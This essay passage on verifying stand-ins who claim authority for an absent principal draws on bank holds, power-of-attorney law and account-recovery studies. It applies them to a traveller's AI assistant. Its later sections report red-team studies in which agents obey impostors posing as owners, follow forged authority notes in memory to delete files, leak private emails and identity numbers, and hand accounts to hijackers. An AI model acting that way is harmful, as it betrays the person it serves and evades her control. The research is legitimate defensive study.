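Since 18 August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data. In an emergency, the provider must comply within eight hours, whereas emergency disclosure in the United States is voluntary. The provider still has time to verify the order by phone.

### Open first and audit later, or hold first and ask

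Hospitals have long let staff act before the checks are finished. Many of their record systems include "break-glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. A doctor who finds an unconscious patient outside her usual ward can open the patient's record at once by giving a reason. The system logs what she reads, and privacy staff can later review the log and discipline her if the reason was false.

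Auditing break-glass access afterward deters misuse because the hospital knows who the doctor is and she has a job to lose. It doesn't deter an impostor with a stolen login. A later audit would also do little to deter a fake emergency data request from an unfamiliar mailbox, because the recipient doesn't know who sent it. There must also be few enough uses to review. At 15 minutes per review, 20 uses a day take five hours to check, but 200 take 50 hours. If staff know that nobody checks, they may start using the emergency route for convenience.

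Banks and brokers can hold a suspicious payment while they ask questions. FINRA's Rule 2165 lets a US brokerage hold a payment or a securities trade if it reasonably believes someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or has an impairment that prevents them from protecting their own interests. Within two business days, the firm must notify the people authorised to use the account and the customer's trusted contact, except anyone it suspects. The hold lasts up to 15 business days, and the firm can extend it to 25 if its own review supports the suspicion. If it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court, it can extend the hold to 55.

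British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024 they have been allowed up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank has to tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, and it has to cover any resulting interest or charges, which discourages careless holds. But a fraudster who has coached his victim well may only have to wait. A grandmother who still believes the supposed bail bondsman after three days can insist on paying him, so the bank needs to use the time to put her in touch with someone unconnected to the scam.

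The traveller's assistant can use both methods. If she allowed it in advance, the assistant can read her husband her insurance policy number as soon as he passes a callback, log this, and tell her and the solicitor. It should hold any payment to a new account. Lifting the hold early amounts to making the payment, so a second, more desperate message shouldn't be enough to lift it.

### When the freeze is the attack

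A threshold of 2 per cent makes a freeze easy to trigger, so someone could use one to hurt the principal without stealing from her. In 2021 somebody reported Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as dead, and Instagram briefly locked him out of his account. An angry former partner could do the same to the traveller by telling her assistant that she has died or that a thief has her card.

A freeze can also make a theft easier. If the assistant blocks the traveller's card and phone because a stranger says they were stolen, she may be stuck abroad with no way to pay or call. The assistant has then induced her unreachability itself, and it can't easily check a later message that says she is in hospital.

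If a wrongful freeze leaves her stranded and costs her £3,000, rather than the £200 in the earlier example, the threshold rises from 2 per cent to 23 per cent (3,000 ÷ 13,000). The assistant can reduce that cost by stopping only large payments and changes to her contact details, while leaving her phone working and her card usable for, say, £150 a day.

The freeze should end after a day unless the assistant has found evidence of its own, and the traveller should be able to lift it sooner through a channel already on record. If more warnings arrive, the assistant should count the time already spent frozen toward the one-day limit. Otherwise, a stranger could extend the freeze for the whole trip by sending a new warning each day.

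## Letting genuine substitutes in

Suppose the traveller really is in hospital, and her husband lost his phone on the way to the airport. He writes to the assistant from a borrowed one and asks it to pay her £600 rent. He can't answer a callback, so the assistant follows its rules and refuses. This is a failure, because she put him on the list for exactly this situation.

False rejections are easy to overlook because a genuine substitute who gives up leaves only a failed check in the log, which looks the same as one left by a blocked impostor. A false acceptance is easier to notice, since money is missing and there is often a police report. Designers should count and investigate both errors, even if one usually does more harm. Checkers who worry only about false acceptances can end up turning away genuine substitutes, as banks do when they refuse valid powers of attorney.

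### When a bank refuses a valid document

A durable power of attorney stays valid after the person who signed it can no longer make her own decisions. *The Bank Says I Need Guardianship for Mom* (2014), a lawyer's article from New Jersey, describes a bank that refused one. The bank wanted the mother to come to the branch and confirm the document or sign a new one, but she had advanced dementia and could do neither. The bank didn't accept "outside powers of attorney", so the manager told her child to apply for guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to manage her affairs.

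The family could no longer supply what the bank was asking for. Next Avenue's *What to Do When Your Power of Attorney Is Powerless*, which summarises New York Times reporting, describes the same problem at other banks, brokerages and credit unions. These institutions insist on their own forms, which the parent may by then no longer be competent to sign.

In a 2002 national survey, 63 per cent of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting institutions to accept powers of attorney, and 17 per cent reported frequent difficulty. The survey is old, and it measured the share of respondents who had this difficulty, not the share of documents that institutions refused.

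Some requests for extra evidence are reasonable. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, describes a woman named McDermott who held a power of attorney for her mother. The investment company Vanguard asked her for a clearer copy, its own certification form and a letter from her mother's doctor. The letter was at least a way to check the claim that her mother couldn't act for herself. USAA, which serves military families, accepted the document but wouldn't discuss the mother with McDermott because she wasn't a USAA member. She took out a free membership, which solved the problem but proved nothing about her identity or authority.

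Families usually give in to financial companies because that is cheaper than fighting them, according to ElderLawAnswers' *Can Financial Companies Refuse to Honor My Parents' DPOA?*. The lawyer who wrote it thinks the companies worry about their own liability if someone misuses a document, not about what going to court costs a family. Those costs fall on people who can least afford them. The Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006)* explains that powers of attorney entered the commission's model laws in 1969 as an inexpensive option for people whose modest assets didn't justify a trust.

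### What the US model law requires

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is a model law that US states can adopt and alter. According to a commentary published by the Maine Legislature, the act's central exchange is that institutions have to accept the holder's authority and in return don't have to investigate the holder.

Section 119 protects anyone who accepts an "acknowledged" power of attorney in good faith, meaning one that a notary or similar official appears to have verified. A bank may rely on the document even if the signature was forged or the principal had revoked the document, as long as the bank didn't actually know. Before accepting, it may ask the holder for a statement of facts under penalty of perjury, an English translation, or a lawyer's opinion on a legal question. It must explain in writing why it wants the legal opinion.

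Under Section 120, the Utah Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney*, in force since May 2025, a bank has seven business days to accept the document or ask for one of those items. It then has five business days after receiving the item to accept the document. It can't insist on a different form. If it refuses without a valid ground, a court can order it to accept the document and pay reasonable legal fees for the case.

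Valid grounds for refusal include knowing that the power has ended, not receiving a requested item, and knowing that someone has reported suspected abuse of the principal by the holder. A bank may also refuse if it believes in good faith that the document is invalid or doesn't cover the request. That exception is broad, since a bank that is sincerely mistaken seems to owe nothing. The section also provides no compensation for a family's losses during the wait, such as late fees or a lost place in a care home.

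State laws also differ. The West Virginia Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged statutory form power of attorney* covers only documents that closely follow the state's own form or meet the rules for military ones, so the deadline may not apply to a valid document that a lawyer drafted differently. Where a deadline does apply, pointing it out may be enough to speed up the bank, according to Nolo's *Can Banks Refuse a Power of Attorney?*. In *My family member signed a power of attorney (POA)*, the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, suggests asking for the branch manager, a supervisor or the bank's lawyer before going to court.

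The Act reduces false rejections partly by shifting the risk of false acceptances. If a bank pays a forger in good faith, the principal bears the risk, although she never signed anything. The designer of an AI assistant shouldn't copy that part, because the assistant works for the principal and both kinds of mistake would harm her. The threat of a perjury charge is also a weak deterrent to a stranger who gives a false name. But the designer can copy the Act's short list of permitted questions, fixed grounds for refusal and deadline.

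### How the UK handles disputes

In the UK, people can take such disputes to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial businesses free of charge. Its guidance, *Power of attorney*, covers complaints that a business refused to deal with a named attorney, took too long to recognise one, or demanded the original document instead of a certified copy. It also covers complaints that a business dealt with someone it shouldn't have, but doesn't indicate how common either kind of error is.

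The ombudsman asks for less paperwork than some banks do. It accepts an ordinary copy or, in England and Wales, an access code that lets it view the power of attorney online. With the code, a genuine attorney doesn't have to post the original or risk losing it. The code should also make forgery harder, because the checker looks at an official record instead of a document the claimant supplied. Few changes reduce both wrongful refusals and successful impersonations, so a designer should look for a similar record before adding another form.

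But the complaint process is slow. A business usually has eight weeks to give its final response, or 15 days if the problem concerns a payment service, before the ombudsman can take the case. The donor's care home fees may be due sooner. When there is a dispute about whether an attorney is abusing the role, a business can protect the donor without deciding who is right. The Financial Ombudsman Service suggests keeping up the regular payments she had agreed and stopping her account from going overdrawn. The business may meanwhile hold back transfers to the attorney's own account.

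### Owners locked out of their own accounts

Companies also turn away genuine owners who ask to get back into their accounts. Two research teams measured how often this happens by posing as users who had lost the second proof of identity that multi-factor authentication requires.

Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Adventures in Recovery Land*, set up a second factor on 78 popular services and then tried to log in without it, with access to their email but not to any backup codes. They regained access in 52.6 per cent of cases, according to their slides. During setup, 28 of the services never mentioned that a user might lose the second factor. On 14 services, users stuck at the login screen saw neither a link to support nor a suggestion to use a backup, although all 14 had a help page about the problem.

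Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, read the help pages of 1,303 websites and found that 321 gave no public information about account recovery. They then created accounts on 71 websites in August and September 2022, waited a week and tried to get in without the second factor. Where there was no automatic route, they wrote to the support team and said they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They regained 37 accounts and lost 30, and the other four websites never answered.

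Thirteen websites asked for identity cards, bank receipts or similar documents, which the researchers declined to send. If all 13 had accepted them, the success rate would have risen from 52 to 70 per cent. Ten websites had strict policies against recovery without the original factor or the configured backup. The researchers couldn't reach support at another six, in some cases because free accounts didn't qualify for help.

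The websites that let them in often relied on weak evidence. For 26 of the 37 recovered accounts, access to the mailbox was enough, so an intruder with that access could probably have got in too. Two websites asked the "account owner" to approve the request but sent the question to the same mailbox, so the researchers approved their own requests. The 71 websites turned away the real owner in 30 cases and would probably have let in a mailbox thief in 26. Making recovery harder or easier on every website would fix only one of these problems.

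Support staff also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that an account was barely used. Some let the researchers back in because it could do no harm, while others said the researchers could simply open a new account. Nine websites restored access after warning that they never would. Such a warning may keep an honest owner who believes it from asking, and an impostor loses nothing by ignoring it.

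Both audits used new accounts with little in them, and their results are several years old, but newer measurements are scarce. The 2024 review of web authentication, *SoK*, found only one academic study of recovery for end-to-end encrypted services, where the provider can't read the user's data and so can't simply restore it. That study found strong evidence that people are likely to misplace their recovery codes over time. Of the 39 websites that gave Amft and colleagues backup codes, only six tried to check that the user had saved them. In *Lost & Found*, a talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, Rao and Sonkeri (2025) discussed the hidden risks of account recovery.

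An attacker who takes over an account can also lock out its owner. In March 2024, 41 US attorneys general wrote to Meta about scammers who took over Facebook and Instagram accounts and changed the passwords. The National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter, said that users who struggled to get help from Meta had turned to their attorneys general. The attorneys general asked Meta for more staff to handle these complaints and for stronger login protection. Stronger protection stops some thieves but also gives owners one more thing they can lose, so it made sense to ask for both.

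### One strict check and 1,000 requests

A check can look very accurate even when most of the people it refuses are genuine. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 requests are fraudulent, and a check stops 95 per cent of impostors and 10 per cent of genuine claimants. It turns away 19 impostors and 98 genuine people, and lets one impostor in. About five in six of the people it refuses are genuine, so accusing them of fraud would usually be wrong.

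The designer can reduce these refusals by using the check less often, without weakening it. Suppose 700 of the 980 genuine claimants need only low-risk help, such as having a message passed on or an existing payment kept going. The assistant gives that help immediately to anyone who asks. The other 280 genuine claimants and all 20 impostors want something larger and face the same check as before, which now turns away 28 genuine claimants.

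Those who fail can then try a second proof that is equally hard to fake. Suppose it admits three-quarters of the remaining genuine claimants and 5 per cent of the remaining impostors.

| Process | Genuine claimants turned away | Impostors who get the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| One check for every request | 98 | 1 |
| Low-risk help at once, the check for larger requests | 28 | 1 |
| The same, with a second proof for those who fail | 7 | About 2 |

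The first change adds no false acceptances for larger requests, but all 20 impostors now receive the low-risk help, so the assistant must limit that help to things an impostor can't use. For example, it can pass a message to the traveller but not read out her reply. The second change accepts 21 more genuine people and about one more impostor, so it is worthwhile unless a false acceptance does more than about 22 times as much harm as a false rejection. It is probably worthwhile for the rent, since the money goes to her usual landlord, but it isn't worthwhile for the sale of her home.

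The second proof helps this much only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If the husband's code words were on the phone he lost, he will fail both.

### Who gets turned away

An average refusal rate of 10 per cent can hide a group that fails far more often. Suppose 880 of the 980 genuine claimants fail the check 5 per cent of the time, and the other 100 fail it 54 per cent of the time. The check turns away 98 people, 54 of them from the smaller group. Asking that group to try again won't help if the same obstacle remains.

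People without documents are one example. Amft and colleagues point out that some countries, including the United States and Switzerland, don't require citizens to have a government identity document. People can also lose their phone and papers together in a bag theft or a house fire. An identity card would be of little use to many websites anyway, because they hold almost no information about the user to compare it with.

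Disability can make an ordinary check impossible to pass. A deaf husband can't take a voice callback, someone whose speech has changed after a stroke may not sound like himself, and a blind caller may struggle to follow gestures shown on a screen. These difficulties aren't evidence of whether the person is genuine, and an assistant that treats hesitation as a sign of fraud will make them worse.

Distance causes other failures. A replacement SIM card may take too long to reach someone on holiday, and a document from one country may not be accepted in another. The Financial Ombudsman Service doesn't accept powers of attorney from outside the UK, and if the donor has lost capacity, only her attorney can complain for her. A daughter who holds a valid foreign power of attorney for a mother with dementia may therefore be unable to use this free complaint route.

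A power of attorney ends at death, so a son who has used one to pay his mother's bills for years loses that authority when she dies. The assistant then has to stop taking his orders, but it can still tell him which papers the executor will need and whom to ask for them.

Some rules also favour legally recognised relatives. In New Jersey, a bank may refuse a power of attorney first presented more than ten years after its date unless the holder is the principal's spouse, parent or a descendant of one of her parents, according to a lawyer quoted by the radio station New Jersey 101.5. The exception covers children and siblings but not an unmarried partner or close friend, who may need the document most because they have no family tie to point to. The traveller's assistant should give the same weight to every name on her list and never ask a partner for a marriage certificate.

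### Making a refusal less likely and less final

The easiest remedy is to prepare while the principal is present. ElderLawAnswers recommends signing each institution's own forms as well as a general power of attorney. Amft and colleagues want services to collect at setup whatever they will require for recovery, and to ask users from time to time to show that a backup still works. The traveller can ask her bank and landlord what they would need from her husband and provide it before she leaves. She can also set up a standing payment for the rent, so that it gets paid without anyone having to prove their authority.

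When someone can't pass the usual check, the assistant should offer another that is about as hard for an impostor to pass. An easier one weakens security, because impostors will claim to need it. These examples assume that the traveller approved the alternatives in advance.

| What stops the genuine substitute | Alternative |
|---|---|
| He has lost the phone on record | He visits a solicitor's office that is on her list, and the assistant rings the office on its recorded number; he also gives a code word |
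| He can't hear or speak on a call | A typed exchange through his recorded account, using the paired code words, plus a code sent to a second recorded contact |
| He has no passport or identity card | Two people from different circles on her list each speak to him and confirm his request to the assistant |
| His document comes from another country | The assistant contacts the issuing court or notary there, using details it found itself |

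If the assistant still refuses, it should say which claim it couldn't confirm and what would settle it. For example, it could tell the husband, "I couldn't confirm this request with you through a contact she recorded," so that he knows what to address. It shouldn't reveal the number it called or how close his code word was, since an impostor would use that in his next attempt.

The husband also needs a way to reach a person. The traveller can name a reviewer in advance, preferably a friend or colleague whose row allows no payments. The solicitor is a poor choice because he takes over if the husband fails. The reviewer should see the whole log and may accept a different proof of identity, but shouldn't be able to raise the husband's limit or add anyone to the list. These limits matter because an impostor will appeal too, and the caller to Clorox's help desk shows that a persuasive story can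 sway someone who has the power to make exceptions.

Finally, the checker needs a deadline, or it can refuse by never deciding. For the rent, the assistant might have an hour to accept the husband's proof or ask for something specific, and a day to decide after it gets an answer. If it runs out of time, the request should go to the reviewer, not be approved automatically. Otherwise an impostor could send papers over a weekend, when nobody can verify them, and wait for the deadline to pass. In the meantime, the assistant can tell the landlord that the rent will be a few days late, without saying why or where the traveller is.

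## What AI agents do when a supposed stand-in gives orders

The checks described so far protect the traveller only if her assistant still carries them out when a persuasive stranger urges it not to. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave under that kind of pressure. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to mislead six agents that could send email, chat on Discord, run commands and remember earlier conversations. Four agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All six ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to such tools. Each agent's owner was its principal, and each agent could edit its own instructions.

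### Orders from people who weren't the owner

Researchers who did not own Mira and Doug, the two Claude agents, asked them to list files, transfer data and run commands. The agents carried out most of these requests, even ones that did not serve their owner's purposes. They refused mainly when a request looked obviously suspicious, such as a request for their own configuration files. Doug also refused to arrange a meeting with his owner, but disclosed the owner's private email address while doing so.

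One researcher told Ash, a Kimi agent, that time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records, mostly of emails unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine others' messages. The researcher had accused Ash of a privacy breach earlier in the conversation, and Ash had apologized, which may have made it more likely to comply.

The same researcher wrote to another Kimi agent, Jarvis, about an invented project. He named the owner, said a team would be emailing the agent, and claimed a deadline. Jarvis had refused a direct request for the Social Security number contained in an email, but when he asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis sent them with the number and the owner's bank account details still in them (the researchers had planted both). A rule about what a claimant may learn therefore has to cover everything in the reply, however the claimant words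 the request.

After Ash refused to give a researcher sensitive information about other users, the researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID, which Discord keeps constant for each account, was still the researcher's, and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, and Ash accepted it. On the researcher's orders, Ash began to shut itself down and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people. The researcher was also able to rename the agent and reassign administrative access.

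### Why the suspicion did not carry over

The new channel started without the first conversation, where Ash's suspicion was recorded. According to Shapira and colleagues, Ash then judged who was writing mainly by display name and tone.

The successful check was also limited. In the first channel, Ash could see that an account it already distrusted had changed its name. Ash saw no such change in the second channel, so it needed to know which ID belonged to the real Chris. The researchers suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's permanent instructions. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also reads email and text messages needs a reliable identifier for each service. The traveller should therefore record her own account identifiers as well as her husband's.

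She should also keep the list of substitutes somewhere only she can change it. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit it and later added a table of banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server.

In one case, an AI agent's real owner stopped the damage. A researcher was upset that the agent, Ash, had published her name and her colleagues' names without consent. She pressed it for larger and larger concessions until it agreed to leave the server. Ash had been promising to leave for more than an hour when its owner, Chris, told it that the server was Ash's own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay. If Chris had been unreachable, nobody else would have had the authority to intervene.

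### What a single failure can show

Shapira and colleagues set out to prove only that an attack can work, and one success is enough for that. They did not estimate how often the agents fail, and persistent testers can find even a rare failure. Suppose twenty people each make ten attempts, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real attackers can also try repeatedly, so a failure that rare would still matter to someone whose savings were at stake.

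The cases can't show which model is safer. The false Chris fooled an agent running on Kimi K2.5, but that doesn't show whether a Claude agent would have accepted him. The software was at an early stage, the researchers had given the agents unusually free access to their machines, and both developers have since released newer models. Some attacks in the study failed, including a manipulation attempt that the agents recognised.

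### False authority in an agent's memory

Leong (2026), an independent researcher, repeated the same test many times to estimate how often models obey a false claim of authority. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports the results for 46 endpoints, the addresses through which programs send text to particular models. The study first appeared in August 2026, but in October Leong corrected its main results and asked readers not to cite the first version for those results.

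The test concerned an agent's memory, the notes it saves and rereads in later conversations. An impostor who gets a false note into the memory needs to fool the agent only once. In the main experiment, an agent that managed files found two notes in its memory. One was an instruction to preserve the files. The other was a forged order, with an official-looking header, to delete a project folder. The agent's permanent instructions told it to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. Leong ran at least 150 trials in each condition and simulated the deletions.

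For comparison, Leong gave the models the same deletion order without the header. These are the results for four models:

| Model | Deleted on the plain order | Deleted when the order claimed authority | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 100% | 64 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 100% | 38 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 82% | 100% | 18 points |

All of GPT-4.1-mini's deletions were due to the claim of authority, but GPT-4.1-nano usually ignored the preservation note even when nobody claimed authority. Training GPT-4.1-nano to recognise false titles would therefore help little, because its larger problem is acting on whatever it finds in its memory.

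Results varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models made no deletions in more than 2,400 trials of this kind, although they could still have a small failure rate. Newer models tended to resist better than older ones from the same company. But small changes to the test could greatly change a model's result, so a score of zero in one test may not be a reliable basis for choosing a model. GPT-5.5 never deleted the folder in the main experiment, but it did so in 28 of 150 trials when Leong presented the false claim in a second form, and in all 150 when the claim took a third form. A differently constructed attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 69 per cent of trials.

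The wording also mattered. Leong tried 50 false claims on 29 endpoints. By the scoring rule fixed in advance, models deleted the protected folder in an average of 1.2 per cent of trials. That rule excluded deletions of the larger folder containing the protected one. Including those raises the average to 12.9 per cent, and counting every deletion raises it to 20.2 per cent. Leong chose the rule that gives 12.9 per cent after seeing the data, but it seems closer to what an owner would care about, since the protected files would be gone either way.

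### A polite request can work better than a title

Ten of the endpoints also received a casual note from a "colleague" who claimed no special role and gave a reason for the deletion: the folder held old scratch files. Each endpoint complied in between 71 and 150 of 150 trials. Six of them, including two Claude models, obeyed this note more often than the one with forged authority. Nothing in this test forbade deletion, but the results suggest that a model trained to distrust grand titles may still obey an ordinary person with a plausible reason. The sister's hospital message reads like a request from such a person.

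An explicit ban seems to help. When Leong told the assistant that it had read-only access and gave it a new set of false claims, 15 models attempted deletion in 1.8 per cent of 7,500 trials. GPT-4.1-mini made 120 of the 132 attempts. Both the ban and the wording of the claims were new, so this result alone doesn't show which lowered the rate. In a smaller test that kept the original false claim, a ban cut deletions by OpenAI's o4-mini from 96 to 40.5 per cent.

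In another test with a ban in place, an operational reason for the deletion never worked in 150 trials. A note claiming that the assistant's permissions had been temporarily raised worked in 53, 50 of them with GPT-4.1-mini. A note telling the traveller's assistant that "the husband's limit has gone up" may therefore be more dangerous than one explaining why he needs the money.

### Doubt that helps and doubt that doesn't

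Leong also instructed ten models to analyse the forged note before acting. Seven, including GPT-5.4, made no deletions under either of two versions of this instruction. Without it, GPT-5.4 had deleted in all 150 trials. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 150 deletions to 6 under the first version, but deleted in all 150 trials again under the second, which was longer and ended with a direction to the model to proceed with the user's request. Anyone who adds such an instruction to an assistant should test the exact wording on the model it uses.

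The August version of the study reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected the false authority in 98.7 per cent of trials and obeyed in 99.3 per cent. The detection figure came from a keyword search, which also matched sentences such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim". When Leong repeated the experiment and had two other models read the answers, there was no case in which both judged that GPT-4.1-mini had called the claim false. It had mostly found the note plausible. In a second series of tests, only 25 of 509 deletions came with a stated doubt, so a model that obeys a forgery usually doesn't question it.

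An agent's suspicion is useful only if it distinguishes forged notes from genuine ones. Asked to analyse a harmless maintenance note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion in all 150 trials, as often as it did with the forgeries, so its suspicion was no evidence of fraud. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged all 150 forgeries and none of the harmless notes. This is encouraging, but Leong used only ten versions of the forged note, fifteen times each, and other models judged the answers without a human check.

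A model can also score zero because it does nothing. In one arrangement, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of the false deletion orders, but also none of 50 authorised ones. A test without legitimate requests would make such a model look perfectly safe.

Leong acknowledges the study's limits. Leong tested the 46 endpoints that were available, not a representative sample, and reached the commercial ones through a gateway, with no proof of which model had answered. Their behaviour also changed between sessions. The tasks involved harmless files, so the results may not carry over to payments, where models could be more careful. The October version doesn't include the code or data others would need to repeat the work.

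### Trusted labels and old promises

An assistant may divide its work among other agents, such as one that reads the mail and another that prepares payments. Mao, Qian and colleagues examined how a coordinating agent decides which of its helpers to trust in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026). In each of 1,890 tasks, the coordinator had four helpers, and the researchers had given one of them a risky goal. They could also change the label showing which model a helper ran on, or whether it belonged to the coordinator's model family, without changing the helper itself.

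Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the coordinator obtained the risky answer. When another helper's evidence contradicted that answer, the coordinator still acted on it in 72 per cent of cases on average. Even when the coordinator had to ask all four helpers, a safer answer was available in 84 per cent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25 per cent. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences tried.

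The 72 per cent does not measure harm. Across 27,826 valid runs, Mao and colleagues counted only 760 in which the risky helper kept its authority after a contradiction. The two Kimi coordinators had the highest rates, at 92 and 100 per cent, yet their runs ended with some of the lowest harm scores. Another model assigned the scores, though it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 96 runs. The lesson for fallback authority is that an assistant needs a rule for what to do after it finds contrary evidence. If the hotel says that the traveller is at breakfast, her assistant should drop the claim that she is in hospital and speak to her, even if the claimant's label looks trustworthy.

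*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) studied pressure from agents that were who they said they were. One agent had permission to prepare a briefing but not to publish it, and a second agent pressed it to publish. Adding a claim that the second agent was the "verification coordinator" made no difference, but the first agent made the unauthorised request in all 60 cases even without that claim, so the experiment could not have shown an increase.

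Reminding the agent of an earlier promise made it much more likely to ask for unauthorised publication. In every case, it had agreed only to prepare a briefing and have the evidence reviewed. It asked for unauthorised publication in 26 of 60 cases without a reminder, and in 58 of 60 when the second agent cited the agreement as a reason to go ahead. An impostor could do the same to the traveller's assistant by first asking it to pass on a get-well message and then writing, "You said you would help us," although the assistant's offer to help adds nothing to the traveller's list.

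In this experiment, showing the agent where the second agent's reports came from raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 47.5 to 76.25 per cent. Adding evidence checks and instructions to compare each request with the actual permissions cut the rate to 15 per cent, without much loss on legitimate tasks. Boots tested one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two fictional tasks, so larger models may behave differently. The result is still consistent with treating identity and authority as separate.

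### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested what an agent does when its principal is unreachable and someone falsely claims the right to act for her. Ash dealt with someone posing as its owner, Leong's models read false official notices, and Mao and colleagues changed labels. Boots used a genuine partner that exaggerated what the agent had agreed to. The forged board minutes in the vending-machine trial came closer because they falsely recorded an overseer's removal, but the people who could have confirmed or denied them could be reached.

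A false sister might succeed more often than a false owner, because the assistant has no account of hers to check against and her story explains the owner's silence. But she wants money, and a model may treat a request for payment more cautiously than a request for a file, which could make her succeed less often. Existing results don't show which impostor would succeed more often, so neither 72 per cent nor 1.2 per cent is a reliable estimate of the chance that an assistant will obey her.

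### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on whose instructions a model should follow. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its main Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, "operators" who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though not blindly. If the traveller uses a commercial assistant built on Claude, the company that sells it is the operator and she is the user.

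Other people in a conversation are not principals, and neither are emails, documents or search results. Anthropic wants Claude to treat any instructions from these sources as information, not commands. Claude should still be considerate towards people who aren't its principals, so it can be kind to the sister without taking her orders.

The constitution also warns that people may imitate Anthropic to manipulate Claude. Claude should assume by default that it isn't talking to Anthropic and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If Anthropic really does ask Claude to stop or pause, it wants Claude to comply, because stopping rarely does harm. For the same reason, the traveller's assistant needs less proof for a short pause than for a payment.

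OpenAI has a similar ranking, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the "Chain of Command". Each instruction has an authority level, and the model should put higher levels first. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of an earlier revision by the blogger thezvi, gives the order as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. The first edition, quoted in thezvi's earlier post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to treat instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as information. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the chain of command, so the ranking probably still applies.

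A written rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and Mira and Doug ran on Claude when they took orders from strangers. This may have happened because OpenClaw presented the strangers' messages to the model in the same way as the owner's, which might have led the model to treat everyone on Discord as a user.

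### The hospital message under these rules

The result of applying these rules to the hospital message depends on how it reaches the assistant.

| How the message arrives | How the rules rank it | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| An email from the "sister" in the traveller's inbox | Information | Decline to pay, and use the news as a reason to check on the traveller |
| An email from the husband | Information, but the traveller has told the assistant to act on his requests | Pay within his row once he has passed the checks and the wait is over |
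| A message typed into the traveller's own chat with the assistant | Probably an instruction from the user | Ask for separate proof before paying anyone new |
| A notice that claims to come from the model's developer | An unverified claim | Ignore the order and tell the traveller |

The third row is the weak point. Anthropic bases a participant's status on their role in the conversation, so someone who picks up the traveller's unlocked laptop may be trusted as much as she is. The false Chris gained a similar advantage by writing to Ash in a private channel. Ranking the sources can't fix this, because it works only if the system already knows which source is which.

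Someone who has no authority to give the assistant orders doesn't gain it by making a request urgent, for example by emailing that the hospital needs the money by five o'clock. But the news may be true, and Anthropic warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so the assistant should start calling the traveller, her husband and the hotel at once.

Suppose nobody answers, and the hospital's switchboard won't confirm that she is a patient. Under the ranking, the assistant need not obey the sister, but it still doesn't know whether the traveller would want it to pay. When models have to fill in missing details, OpenAI asks them to control real-world side effects carefully, which favours calling the hotel again over transferring money to an unknown account. Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on agents that work more independently.

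The traveller can fill this gap before she leaves. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but says firm rules make the most sense where mistakes would be serious or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Both conditions apply to payments from her bank account. She could write, "If nobody on my list can confirm a new payment, don't make it. Keep paying my usual bills, and keep trying to reach me."

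## Enforcing the rule outside the model

"Don't make a new payment unless somebody on my list confirms it" is a good instruction, but if it exists only as text that the model reads, a persuasive stranger may still talk the model into breaking it. The traveller can instead enforce the rule with a separate program that her assistant can't edit or overrule. A series of Instagram takeovers in spring 2026 shows why this matters and how such a program can fail.

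### The Instagram takeovers

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was rolling out an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). The product page, Meta's *Customer support*, says the assistant can "take action for you directly" and lists resetting passwords and changing contact details among its tasks. This gave an AI system much the same power over accounts as Clorox's help desk had.

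Hackers soon found a way to use it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker disguised his location, started a password reset and asked the chatbot to link the account to a new email address. The chatbot sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let him choose a new password even though it proved only that he could read a mailbox he had supplied.

According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach occurred on 17 April and affected 20,225 people, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. The attacks may have begun before 17 April, because hackers had been discussing the method on Telegram since March, according to 404 Media's reporting cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026).

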